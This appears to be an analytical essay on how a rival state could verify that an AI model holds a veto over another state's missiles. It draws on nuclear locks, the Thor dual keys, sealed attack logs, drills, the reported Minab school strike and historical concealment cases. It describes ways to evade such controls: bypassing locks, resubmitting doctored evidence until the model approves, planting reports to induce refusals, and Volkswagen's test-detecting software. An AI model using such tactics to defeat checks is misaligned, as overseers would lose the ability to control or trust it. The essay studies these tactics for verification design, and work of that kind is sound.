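American nuclear weapons have locks that require a person's consent. These locks, called permissive action links (PALs), prevent a weapon from detonating until someone enters the right code. According to Bellovin (2004), the original order to install PALs dates from June 1962, and the original motive was to stop allies from using American weapons without permission.

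The allies had ample opportunity to use American nuclear weapons without American consent. At a German airfield, American inspectors found an aircraft loaded with American nuclear weapons and a German pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When the physicist Harold Agnew asked what he would do if the pilot tried to take off, the sentry said he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

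The earliest locks had three-digit mechanical combinations, while later PALs used codes of up to 12 digits. Designers also buried the locks deep inside the weapons, because early ones were fairly easy to wire around. In the more advanced types, entering too many wrong codes or trying to bypass the lock disables the weapon, which then has to go back to the factory.

With a permissive action link (PAL), the American government could be confident that a weapon in Germany was useless without the code, but the Soviet Union couldn't, because it had no way to inspect the locks. A PAL also couldn't show who had made a decision, since it would open for anyone who had the code. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, later wrote that the Air Force had set the unlocking code at its Minuteman silos to eight zeros. The Air Force denied this. If Blair was right, the silos had real locks, but they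 didn't restrain anyone who knew the code was all zeros.

Britain and the United States used a different arrangement for the 60 American Thor missiles they agreed in 1958 to station in England. Royal Air Force crews operated the missiles, but the McMahon Act, an American law, kept the warheads under American control (Harrington Museum, *Thor in the United Kingdom*). According to *The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000), each government sent orders down its own chain of command to the squadrons, where a British officer and an American officer had separate keys. The British key started the launch sequence and the American key armed the warhead, so either government could physically prevent a launch.

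Both governments needed the keys partly to satisfy critics at home. The Labour opposition had attacked the British government for lacking control over American weapons, and during the negotiations the government asked for a paragraph that would "at least appear to give the UK some physical control". American officials had assured Congress that American warheads would stay in American custody, separate from the missiles.

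That assurance didn't last. After a decision in May 1960, the warheads stayed on the missiles. Thor could then be made ready in 15 minutes, compared with up to 57 hours if the warheads had been in a central store. A memorandum to the US Secretary of State, Christian Herter, objected that the only real American control was now one of the two firing keys, and that Britain could claim "exclusive custody" on the same grounds. Neither government had sole control, because either could block a launch by withholding its key.

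The British, whose people ran the Thor sites, had a firmer veto than the Americans. In 1960 a British launch officer accidentally armed a Thor by leaning on the American keyway, and engineers had to correct the fault in all the missiles. Another British officer recalled that devising ways around the dual keys was "a game we all played". Thor never had PALs, and Twigge and Scott think it "perhaps not impossible" that British crews could have armed their missiles in a crisis. But they find it virtually inconceivable that the Americans could have overridden the British veto, because only one American took part in the launch procedure. At A's missile command, A's people run everything, and B doesn't have even one officer with a key.

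### Options for AI-enabled weapons

Harack and colleagues examine ways to control the AI inside a weapon or other mobile device. A's verified model runs at a headquarters instead, but B could apply some of these methods to the headquarters computer and others to the launchers.

| Option | What it would show | Verdict of Harack and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Limit what the onboard AI can control | The AI can't reach certain functions, such as firing | Technically possible, but states may not tolerate the inspections |
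| Check the loaded model's fingerprint | The approved model is in the device | The least speculative way to show this, but feasibility is very uncertain |
| Require a licence | The chip runs only a model with a signed permission | Speculative, because no reliable licensing system for chips exists yet |
| Pair the device with one model | The device can't run another model, and nobody can copy the model to other hardware | Highly speculative, and rules out updates |

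To prove that an AI can't fire a weapon, A would have to show the weapon's design to an inspector or a neutral party, probably allow a physical demonstration, and repeat the check for every device of that type. Harack and colleagues doubt that states would agree, because almost any detail of a weapon's design could help an enemy plan countermeasures.

For the fingerprint check, A and B would load the model together in a facility both had inspected. The device would encrypt the model with its own key, and B would record the encrypted version's fingerprint. B could later recheck the fingerprint, perhaps even on wreckage from a battlefield, without being able to read the model. Harack and colleagues know of no existing hardware or facility that could do this, but think several years of focused effort might produce them.

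They also suggest a timed test that B could run on the headquarters computer. B would send a random problem that a chip could solve within about 50 milliseconds only if the verified model was already in its memory. Loading the model would take at least several seconds, so A couldn't run a different model and switch to the verified one in time. Researchers would still have to invent a suitable problem.

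Pairing would rely on a physical unclonable function, an object whose tiny irregularities serve as a secret key. In one version, the object is a casing around the chip. The device encrypts the model with the casing's key and then blows internal fuses so that nobody can install another model. If someone tampers with the casing, the key is lost and the model becomes unreadable. Ordinary knocks might also destroy the key, and Harack and colleagues don't know whether such a casing could survive normal use in a weapon.

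Fingerprints, licences and pairing would help B establish which model a machine was running, but a launcher could still ignore that model. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) proposes something closer to a consent lock. A weapon would have "verification zones", which inspectors may examine, and "quarantine zones", which stay secret. Inspectors would assume that any quarantine zone might contain an AI. A checkpoint in front of the firing system would accept commands only from authorised sources, and its software could be simple enough for an inspector to understand.

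Mittelsteadt's design is meant to let inspectors trace a firing order to a human. A and B could adapt it so that the checkpoint blocks any order without the verified model's signature. Existing weapons may be hard to modify because their parts are often too interconnected to separate. Mittelsteadt expects states would have to introduce such designs gradually, as they develop new systems.

### Changes after the inspection

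A could alter the software as soon as B's inspectors left, which Harack and colleagues call the software update problem. Mittelsteadt suggests that inspectors keep a fingerprint of the approved code and compare it with a new one on each visit. A device could also calculate and broadcast the fingerprint at intervals, so B wouldn't have to wait for the next visit to check.

B could see from a changed fingerprint that the software was different, but not whether the change was harmless. Armed forces update software often, sometimes to fix a security flaw that an enemy could exploit within days. If A had to wait for B to examine each update, its missiles might stay vulnerable in the meantime. But letting A install updates first and explain them later would also let it install a bypass.

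A and B could reduce this problem by keeping the lock separate from the model. The lock only has to check a signature, a number and a time, so its software might not need an update for years. The model would probably need to change more often, for instance when A bought a new type of radar, and B would have to examine the model again each time.

### Testing the lock at A's missile command

The treaty between A and B covers orders to fire, to move launchers and to raise the alert level. A lock works well against firing because it can interrupt the circuit. It is less effective against movement, since A could tow a launcher whose engine wouldn't start. Raising the alert level may involve little more than cancelling leave and calling crews to their posts, which no lock can prevent.

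A lock also has no effect on weapons that don't have one. Suppose A fits locks to all 100 of its declared launchers but hides 10 others. Those 10 would be far too few for a surprise attack that takes at least 80 missiles, but if each missile could destroy a city, they would be far more than B could accept. Even the United States, which had no reason to deceive itself, was slow to fit locks to its own weapons. In 1981, almost 20 years after the first order, about half of its nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical locks.

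For launchers that do have locks, B faces a harder problem than PAL designers did, because A owns the launchers. PAL designers wanted their locks to defeat a thief who had the weapon, its drawings and the skills of a national laboratory. A has all of these and also owns the factory that repairs disabled weapons. Given enough time, A could probably remove any lock, so B would be relying on the locks to delay A and leave evidence. If removing one takes a team two days and A has 20 trained teams, unlocking 100 launchers takes 10 days. Monthly inspections could miss the work, whereas seals that reported tampering within an hour would give B more than a week's warning before all 100 were unlocked.

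A would also have an honest reason to want a way around the lock. Thor squadrons had backup communications so that a subordinate headquarters could take command if an attack destroyed the main one. If A's launchers needed a signature from a single building, B could disable them all by bombing it. But if the locks opened whenever the model stopped responding, the generals could bypass it by unplugging it. A could install copies of the model at several sites, each with its own signing hardware, which would give an attacker more targets to destroy but also give B more sites to inspect.

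Even a perfect lock would only force the generals to get the model's approval before a launch; it wouldn't prevent or reveal a decision made before they asked. If the model refused, they could change the supporting evidence and try again. If each false file had a 2% chance of persuading the model, independently of earlier attempts, the chance of at least one approval in 50 attempts would be about 64%. B would want a limit on resubmissions, much as some PALs limit the number of wrong codes.

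### Why a veto is easier to prove than sole control

A veto doesn't depend on who drafted an order, so B can check it one launcher at a time, looking for any way to complete the firing circuit without the model's signature. This is difficult, but each launcher is a known object of limited size.

A lock can stop a crew from firing without the model's consent, but it can't prove that the model has sole control, because the crew could still refuse the model's order to fire. To rule out refusal, A would have to remove the crew and connect the model directly to the missiles.

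Even if the verified model had a working veto over every launcher, the hidden decision-maker could still choose targets, plan exercises and decide when to use force within the treaty's limits. But if B mainly feared a forbidden launch, the veto would give B most of what it wanted, even though the decoy deployment otherwise continued.

The veto couldn't make A withdraw launchers already too close to the border, or call off a military exercise that was alarming B. It also wouldn't restrain A's aircraft, submarines or computer attacks unless they had their own locks, and a computer attack might not pass through any equipment that B could inspect.

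### Who holds the off-switch?

A lock that B trusted could also stop A's missiles from working in a war, so A would want to know who else could operate it. Pakistan had a similar worry about American technology. After 11 September 2001, the United States debated whether to share PALs with Pakistan but decided that legal restrictions prevented it, according to a New York Times report quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *No PALs For Paks* (2007). Dawn, summarising the report, wrote that the Pakistanis suspected American technology in their warheads might contain a secret "kill switch".

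A has more reason to worry than Pakistan did, because B is a rival and its experts have examined the model that can block A's missiles. They may have learned which kinds of report make it refuse. In a crisis, B could try to block a launch without a hidden switch by planting such reports in A's radar network.

The choice of who controls the approvals is also political. Harack and colleagues compare three arrangements for licensing AI chips, and a consent lock would raise the same issues:

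- If A runs the system and B monitors it, A can leave the agreement and keep full use of its hardware. B gets less protection against a change of mind.
- If B runs it, leaving becomes costly for A, but B gains arbitrary power over equipment that A owns.
- If several parties share control and all must agree, each has a veto. With five keys in five places, destroying one place would block every future approval. A rule that needed only three of the five keys would avoid this.

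Harack and colleagues note that mutual vulnerability is already central to nuclear deterrence, so two states might accept such power over each other. But neither seems likely to accept it for the missiles it relies on to deter the other. A would probably insist on running the system itself, which would leave B depending on the locks and seals.

### The conflict with human control

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). Dawn reported that China's official summary of the meeting echoed this point. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

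Giving a model sole control of nuclear missiles would plainly contradict the statement. A veto is harder to judge because humans would still make every decision to fire, but the model could block a launch that A's president had ordered. A could reasonably object that its president no longer controlled the decision.

A could restore human control by giving a senior officer the power to override the model. But the officer could then fire without the model's consent, which the lock was meant to prevent. A and B might compromise on an override that automatically alerted B. B would then have a warning instead of a guarantee, and the warning might come only minutes before a launch.

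In November 2026, the leaders of American AI companies were divided over the wider question of handing decisions to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees had come to believe that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also cited February interviews with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In one, Amodei said of life-critical cases that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In another, he argued that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be "needed for the defense of democracy" if adversaries deployed them first. He had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

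Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Neither named Anthropic, but a spokesperson for the company replied that Amodei had often advocated human control of AI and that the company trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

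Amodei responded the same day. He wrote that it was "absurd to suggest" that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI, and argued that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). According to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), he opposed handing over governance but thought more autonomy for AI was clearly desirable in many specific tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with him. But Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks (The Straits Times,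 2026, *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*).

None of these remarks concerned a model whose only power is to refuse an order. Amodei's distinction between governance and tasks doesn't settle that case, because checking an order against a treaty is a narrow task, but refusing the order would overrule a government.

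## Can records and tests show who made a decision?

B needs evidence that a machine's ruling determined what the crews did. A ban on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, would need evidence of the opposite, that a person made the decision. Researchers have worked on how to show that a person decided since at least 2013. Much of their method would also suit A's missile command, and it could cover actions that no lock can stop, such as towing a launcher.

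### Sealing the record of an attack

A drone that attacks by itself may look identical to one that a pilot controls remotely. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) warned that converting one into the other could be as simple as changing a software setting. Inspectors could hardly prove that no such setting existed, and armed forces would not let them search for it. The paper therefore proposed checking, after an attack, whether a person had controlled it, instead of inspecting the software. *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* (Gubrud, 2014) described this as verifying human control instead of the absence of autonomy.

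The scheme has seven steps:

1. An operator and a commander, who are both accountable for the attack, identify themselves with codes. Physical keys might hold these codes, and the weapon would not work without them.
2. The control station records what the operator sees, the operator's hands on the controls, and the commands that the console receives.
3. The state keeps the part of this recording that leads up to and includes the choice of target and the command to attack.
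4. A "glass box", a device whose hardware and software are open to all parties, calculates a hash of the recording and stores it with the time of the command.
5. A second glass box, on the weapon, registers the shot and its time. It also stores the hash it receives from the control station.
6. Inspectors from a treaty organisation visit periodically, check the boxes, and copy the hashes and times.
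7. If an attack looks suspicious, the organisation asks the state for the recording, calculates its hash again and compares the two.

A hash is the same kind of short code as a model's fingerprint. Once the inspectors have the recording's hash, the state can't edit the recording unnoticed, but the inspectors can't work out from the hash what happened in the attack.

The hash keeps a recording secret only if B can't guess what was recorded. Video is impossible to guess, but a short text may not be. Suppose an entry in A's log contained only a launcher number from 1 to 100, one of three actions and the minute of the day, of which there are 1,440. B could hash all 432,000 possible entries in about a second and see which one matched the hash from A. A could prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it.

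Investigators can also check the two glass boxes against each other. If the weapon fired before the operator gave the command, the command can't have caused the shot. If the weapon's box contains the console's hash, the weapon and console were in contact at the time of the attack.

Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, restated the scheme and added some details. The organisation would choose which attacks to check, either at random or in response to suspicions, and would wait until the recordings no longer mattered to the fighting, probably for months but not much more than a year. A weapon that destroys itself in the attack would send its data to the control station first. Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible, because armed forces already record their remote-controlled attacks and the hashing software is widely used. But he writes that researchers still need to study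 cheating systematically, and that nobody knows whether states will agree to release the recordings.

Altmann suggests that hashing could ensure that the recordings are "correct and complete", which overstates what hashing can do. A matching hash shows only that nobody has changed the recording since the glass box sealed it. A state could film an actor pressing buttons while a computer chose the target, and the hash of that film would still match. Gubrud and Altmann had conceded that it is hard to prove that a particular person gave a command. They also wanted commanders to have enough information to judge a target without relying on a machine's assessment, but a video of someone's hands can't show what that person relied on.

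### Clues that don't depend on the owner's records

Other evidence may come from the battlefield. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, suggests looking for reactions too fast for a human, or for hundreds of drones adapting to events together, which individual operators could hardly manage. Investigators could also examine wreckage. A drone that had no means of receiving remote commands almost certainly acted alone, while one without a specialised AI chip probably couldn't have done so. Kallenborn doesn't expect this to settle every case, because military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves.

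A reaction within a hundredth of a second is too fast for a person, but a ten-second delay doesn't rule out a computer, because a computer can be programmed to wait. B could instead compare the crews' reactions with the verified model's usual pace. If the model needs two minutes for a ruling and the launchers start moving 30 seconds after an alarm, the crews didn't wait for it. If the launchers start moving after three minutes, the crews may have been waiting for the model, the generals or both.

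### A sealed log for the verified model

At A's headquarters, a glass box would seal the recording, which would contain each order, the reports the staff submitted with it, and the model's ruling. Boxes on the launchers would record movement and firing, and store the hash of the approval that came with the order. Unlike a consent lock, these boxes wouldn't block anything, but their records would show if a launcher had moved without approval.

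If everything worked, B could be confident that the logged file and ruling had not changed since the box sealed them, and could see whether the ruling came before the launchers moved. This would expose officers who sent an order at 9:00 and consulted the model at 9:10.

Officers who waited for the model's approval before acting would escape detection. Suppose the generals decide at 8:00 to move ten launchers. The headquarters staff write the order at 8:30, the model approves it at 8:32, and the launchers leave at 9:00. An honest command that first thought of the move at 8:30 would produce the same entries. The log begins when someone submits an order, so it contains no evidence of where the decision originated. That matters little if the model has only a veto, but if the treaty made it the sole decision-maker, the log would show no sign of the violation.

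The log also can't show whether the staff selected the model's inputs, but it stops them from changing the file later. If B learns a year later that A's radar had tracked an approaching aircraft turning back, the sealed file will show whether the model received the radar report.

The sooner B gets the hashes, the more it can trust the recorded times. Until then, its only evidence of the times is a clock in a building that A controls. If B collected the hashes on monthly visits, A would have up to a month to tamper with the clock and add an entry. Altmann's alternative, sending the hashes over a secure channel, could reduce this to minutes. The box could also calculate each hash from the new entry and the previous hash, so that nobody could insert or remove an entry without changing all the later hashes. But hashes cannot reveal an order that A never entered.

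### Checking for missing entries

B can test whether the log is complete by comparing it with actions B has observed by satellite or through other intelligence. Each of these actions should match an entry in which the model approved it beforehand. As with proof of inference, A has to hand over the hashes before B reveals which cases it will check.

Suppose B independently sees 40 of A's launcher movements in a year. If 5% of movements bypass the model and never enter the log, each movement B sees has a 95% chance of being logged. The chance that all 40 are logged is 0.95^40, or about 13%, so B has about an 87% chance of finding at least one missing entry. If 20% of movements bypass the model, B is almost certain to find one.

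| Share of movements that bypass the model | B sees 10 | B sees 40 | B sees 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 33% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 87% | 99% |
| 20% | 89% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

B doesn't have to see most of what A does, because forty observations give about the same chance of detection whether A moves its launchers 1,000 or 100,000 times a year.

But the calculation assumes that B is equally likely to see any movement. A would try to make its unlogged movements under cloud or at night. If B were one-fifth as likely to see those as ordinary ones, its chance of finding a missing entry in the 5% case would fall from 87% to about 34%.

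Equipment faults can also cause false alarms. If faulty equipment fails to log 1% of movements at a command that always obeys its model, B still has a 33% chance of finding a missing entry. B could wait for two missing entries before accusing A, which would cut the risk of a false alarm to about 6%. But B's chance of catching a command that bypasses the model 5% of the time would also fall, to about 60%.

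A might try to defeat the check by filling the log with approvals for movements that never take place, so that any real movement has a matching entry. B could check for this by comparing the number of movements it sees with the number it would expect to see from the log. If B normally sees one movement in ten and the log lists 800, it should have seen about 80. Seeing only 40 would be a reason to question the log.

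The most serious orders remain the hardest to check. If the generals bypass the model only for those orders, the log may have no gaps until they give one. B also can't look for a missing entry unless it saw the action, and a telephone call raising the alert level may leave nothing for B to see.

### Exercises, replays and altered rulings

The influence measure depends on what the crews would have done if the model had ruled differently. A log can't show that, so B would need to run tests.

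An exercise held at an hour's notice would test whether the official procedure works at all. A's staff would receive a mock warning, and B's observers would follow an order through the model to the crews. If the crews didn't recognise the model's ruling, or telephoned another building to ask what to do, B would have good reason to doubt that the model normally makes the decisions. But a well-prepared decoy would pass, because the generals could stay out of the exercise and let the model decide.

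Inspectors could also replay a real case from the sealed log in a neutral data centre. They would run the model on the original file, then change one report at a time to see which ones affected the ruling. Suppose the model approved a higher alert level because radar showed six of B's aircraft approaching. B had told A 20 minutes earlier that the flight was a rescue exercise, but the message wasn't in the file. If the model rejects the higher alert level once the inspectors add the message, the omission changed the outcome.

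A single omission could be a clerk's mistake. But suppose B found eight decisive omissions, and all of them had made the model more likely to approve. If innocent mistakes were equally likely to work in either direction, the chance of all eight favoring approval would be 1 in 256.

Replays are probably B's best check on selected inputs, although they work only for facts that B knows from elsewhere. B would also learn more from them about which reports make the model refuse, so A might allow only a few changes for each case. A replay involves only the model, so B can't use it to find out whether the crews obeyed.

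To test the crews, inspectors would have to alter the model's rulings during a drill. Suppose the crews practise 20 movements that the model would approve, and a device that both states trust changes ten randomly chosen approvals into refusals. If the crews make all 20 movements anyway, they are taking orders from somewhere else. If the command ignores one refusal in five, it has an 89% chance of ignoring at least one of the ten.

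Turning refusals into approvals would be more dangerous, because a crew might carry out an order that the model had good reason to stop. False refusals could also do harm, because crews who know that some are fake may start telephoning to check before they obey, which would weaken the model's real authority. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes a gentler test for military AI agents, using small, harmless corrections that look like routine commands. B could similarly place its false refusals among orders to move fuel trucks.

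### From a drill to a crisis

Failing one of these tests would be strong evidence against A, but passing would be only weak evidence in its favour. Suppose an honest command passes 98% of drills, because crews sometimes make mistakes, and a decoy passes 95%, because the generals know when observers are present. If B starts with a 60% estimate that the command is a decoy, one pass lowers that estimate only to about 59%. Ten independent passes would lower it to about 52%. The real effect would probably be smaller, since a decoy that is ready for one drill is likely to be ready for the next.

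B would learn more if A couldn't tell a drill from a real event, but then A's crews might believe a war had started.

The stakes are also lower in a drill. The generals lose nothing by accepting a refusal to move an unarmed launcher, but if they believed missiles were already on their way, accepting a refusal might mean losing the launchers. Even an honest A can't be sure how its officers would react, because they have never faced that choice. Drills can show that the crews follow the model when nobody badly wants to overrule it, but B is worried about what would happen if somebody did.

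### The Minab school strike

The American air campaign against Iran in 2026 shows how hard it can be to trace an AI system's part in a real decision. After a missile hit an elementary school in Minab, many people wanted to know whether AI had contributed. The campaign did not involve a decoy deployment, since no foreign inspectors had examined the AI and nobody had promised that it would govern the strikes.

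The strike took place on 28 February, the first day of the war. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that it killed 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Iranian state media gave a higher toll. American forces were using the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform made by the software company Palantir, and hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Anthropic's model Claude reportedly ran within Maven.

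Reports differ on Claude's role in targeting. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (2026), Maven uses Claude and other AI tools to generate targets, rank them and help match weapons to them. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a smaller role, in which Claude scans and summarises documents. Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* reported that Claude doesn't directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. None of these accounts establishes what, if anything, Claude did in the Minab case.

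In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a Bloomberg interview that "we don't know exactly how these models were used", but he thought the military had followed Anthropic's principle that "a human makes the final decision". The Next Web objected that Amodei couldn't know this without knowing how the military had used the model. The objection is fair. Even proof that an officer approved the strike would establish only formal authority, because the officer's real authority would depend on how far he or she could check what the system presented.

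A thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds. Officers may have had longer for each, because many people could work at once and some targets had been on lists for years. Albergotti's sources thought the Minab site had probably been on a list that long, and said human reviewers would have looked at it again in the day or two before the strike.

Those sources blamed human analysts, who had failed to notice changes in satellite images or to record that the site contained a school. Officials in the Oman Observer report also thought new technology was an unlikely cause. Later accounts gave AI a larger role. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon's investigation had found outdated intelligence, a wrong classification, rushed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. These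 accounts may be compatible, since a fast system can pass on an old human error before anyone checks it. The Pentagon still hadn't released its findings by 26 November, according to O'Connor.

The military had gathered much of the evidence months earlier. Cohen reported in July, in CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that the investigator's findings had reached US Central Command in April. Sources told CNN that the command had let only a handful of officers see what the interviews revealed, and that leaders hadn't ordered a standard intelligence review. A US official replied that the investigation was meant to replace that review, and that the findings needed further study because the failures went back years. About two dozen senators complained that Congress hadn't received the investigation report.

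Gubrud and Altmann's scheme relies on the state to open its records at the end. The United States had no treaty obligation to do so in this case, whereas an agreement like A and B's would create one. But a command that withholds a report from its own legislature may be even less willing to give recordings to a rival.

A sealed log would have helped answer some of the questions about Minab. CNN's sources said senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that the intelligence on some Iranian targets was badly out of date. A recording of the approving officer's screen could have shown whether such a warning appeared.

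A sealed record of what the commanders saw would have been less useful for finding another piece of evidence. An analyst had flagged changes at the site in 2019, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times report. The analyst's digital tool had no link to the official target database, so the information never reached the commanders. The record would have been authentic, but it wouldn't have contained the analyst's note. If B found a similar gap in one of A's files, it couldn't tell from the log whether A's staff had withheld a report or had never connected two databases.

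## How have hidden programmes and hidden decision-makers been found out?

A's people keep the log, operate the launchers and decide which buildings B may enter, so B also needs evidence that A doesn't control. Outsiders have uncovered large deceptions, usually with the help of an insider or a measurement that the cheat hadn't prepared for. The table compares three deceptions that failed with one that succeeded, Ultra. Ultra is the closest to a decoy deployment because it hid where military decisions came from.

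| | The front | What outsiders saw | How long it held | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biopreparat | Civilian medical research | Laboratories with plausible peaceful uses | About 16 years | A defecting institute director |
| Iraq | Partial declarations and partly real destruction of weapons | Surrendered weapons and missing records | Over four years | A defector from the ruling family |
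| Volkswagen | Cars that ran cleanly during official tests | Passing test results | About seven years | Road tests, then an employee |
| Ultra | Reconnaissance flights that "found" enemy ships | An aircraft, then an attack | The whole war | Nothing, until people who had worked on it told the public |

### Biopreparat and its defectors

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then expanded its programme to make them. In 1973 it set up Biopreparat, which *The Trilateral Agreement* (Kelly, 2002) describes as a "civilian" cover for weapons research, development and production. At its height it had 52 sites and probably at least 50,000 staff, according to *Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999). Civilian work never made up much more than 15% of the activity at any site, but the cover was plausible because vaccine and weapons research need much of the same equipment.

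Western governments suspected the Soviet programme long before they had proof. According to The Spectator (1993), the CIA blamed weapons research for a 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, and the Kremlin denied this at the time. Britain and the United States had much more intelligence by the mid-1980s, but Kelly writes that their leaders paid attention only after Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain in 1989. Pasechnik had directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and could describe the work in detail.

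British and American experts visited four Soviet institutes in January 1991. The two sides had negotiated the terms at length, which gave officials time to clean up and prepare cover stories. In Leningrad the hosts said their milling machines were for grinding salt. At Obolensk they cited quarantine rules to keep the visitors out of the plague laboratories. At Koltsovo technical staff admitted to working on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them.

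Later visits found aerosol test chambers, large production halls in hardened buildings, and safety barriers stricter than the current work required. Kelly says these findings confirmed the intelligence but were not a "smoking gun". The visitors relied on defectors to judge what their hosts told them. One defector, Kanatjan Alibekov, was a former deputy director of Biopreparat. He had been on the Soviet side during the first visits and later confirmed that the hosts had deceived the visitors.

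Even with this help, the inspectors never reached the centre of the programme. At two chemical plants, Russia insisted on a legal definition of the site that kept the inspectors out of suspicious facilities next door. A could use the same argument to keep B out of the generals' building. Russia also refused to open its military laboratories. Kelly places Biopreparat at the edge of a programme whose military part was still secret in 2002.

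The defectors knew much more about the work than about who had ordered it. Zilinskas (2016) explains in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that even Biopreparat's managers lacked clearance to know about high-level decisions. The official documents remain classified, and some of what historians know comes from military scientists who talked to Biopreparat colleagues in relaxed moments. B would face the same problem with an informant from A's headquarters, who might know that something was wrong without knowing who was really in charge.

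### Iraq and the investigation of concealment itself

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles. It created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to check that Iraq complied, and gave it the right to go anywhere at any time. *Observations and Lessons Learned*, by UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, says these powers are unlikely to be a model for future inspections because the Council imposed them after a war.

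*Iraq Concealment*, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies published in 2008, is UNSCOM's account from the late 1990s of how Iraq hid its weapons. In April 1991 Iraq understated its missiles and chemical weapons and did not mention its biological weapons. That June, Iraqi officials kept inspectors from reaching undeclared nuclear equipment at a military site, but the inspectors photographed it. Within days Iraq formed a high-level committee, which decided to admit the nuclear programme. UNSCOM understood that the same committee ordered the secret destruction of other weapons.

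Iraq announced this destruction in March 1992 and said it had kept no records. It had destroyed some material, which made it easier to claim that it had destroyed the rest. In June 1995 UNSCOM was ready to consider moving its missile and chemical investigations to routine monitoring. Two months later Hussein Kamal, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's military industry, defected. Iraq handed over 150 boxes of documents and blamed Kamal for hiding them. UNSCOM concluded that it had failed for more than four years to notice a concealment programme run at a very senior level.

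The inspectors then began to investigate how Iraq hid things, as well as what it had hidden. According to the Washington Institute, a research organisation, they shifted their main focus from suspected weapons sites to four security organisations, including the Special Republican Guard and the Special Security Organization.

Iraq said it had taken about ten truckloads of missile parts to a dry riverbed at Al Alam for destruction in July 1991. UNSCOM discovered that more than 100 vehicles had been there in the first week of that month and had left before any destruction began. Inspectors searched government and security offices in the region for records of the convoy and found none. But they learned that convoys under Special Security could pass checkpoints without papers, which explained how so many vehicles could have moved without leaving a record.

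B could investigate A's command in a similar way. It could ask who can send the crews a message without logging it, or enter the headquarters without signing in, instead of searching for the second AI system. B would then know which people could conceal a decision-maker, though this would not prove that one existed.

UNSCOM's approach led to confrontations because the Special Republican Guard also protected the regime. Attempts to inspect its sites caused standoffs in March and June 1996, according to the Washington Institute. Iraq then promised access if its "legitimate" security concerns were respected, but continued to obstruct the inspectors. Charles Duelfer, UNSCOM's former deputy head, told the Washington File (2002) that Iraq's security services had also compiled profiles of the inspectors, tracked their travel and gathered intelligence on their plans. UNSCOM conceded that its inspections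 of the concealment organisation had been inconclusive and had caused considerable political damage.

They also left a misleading impression. In 1999 Davis reported that UNSCOM had no confidence that Iraq had abandoned its biological weapons programme. But Duelfer (2010) later acknowledged that Iraq had no militarily significant stocks of such weapons when American forces occupied Baghdad in April 2003. Iraq had deceived the inspectors in the early 1990s, and its officials kept behaving as though they had something to hide. Similarly, if B caught A's officers hiding a building, B would know that A had a secret but not what it was. The building might contain spare radios or a bunker for the president.

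### Volkswagen's diesel software

Volkswagen began selling diesel cars in the United States in 2008 with software that could recognise an official emissions test. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found that the software used clues such as the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. In a laboratory, a car's wheels turn on rollers while nobody steers. When the software detected a test, it ran the emission controls fully. On the road it reduced them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

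In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University drove three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments on board, in a study commissioned by the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group. One Volkswagen emitted roughly 15 to 35 times the American limit, and another 5 to 20 times, although both passed in the laboratory. More laboratory tests of the same kind would not have revealed this, because each one would have switched the emissions controls on. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so the fault did not lie in diesel engines or in the instruments.

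The researchers published their results in May 2014 without knowing the cause. Volkswagen offered technical explanations for more than a year and recalled cars for a software update that didn't solve the problem. Regulators then withheld approval for the next year's models. According to the facts Volkswagen accepted when it later pleaded guilty, an employee ignored instructions from superiors in August 2015 and told California officials that the cars behaved differently during tests. The company admitted cheating in September.

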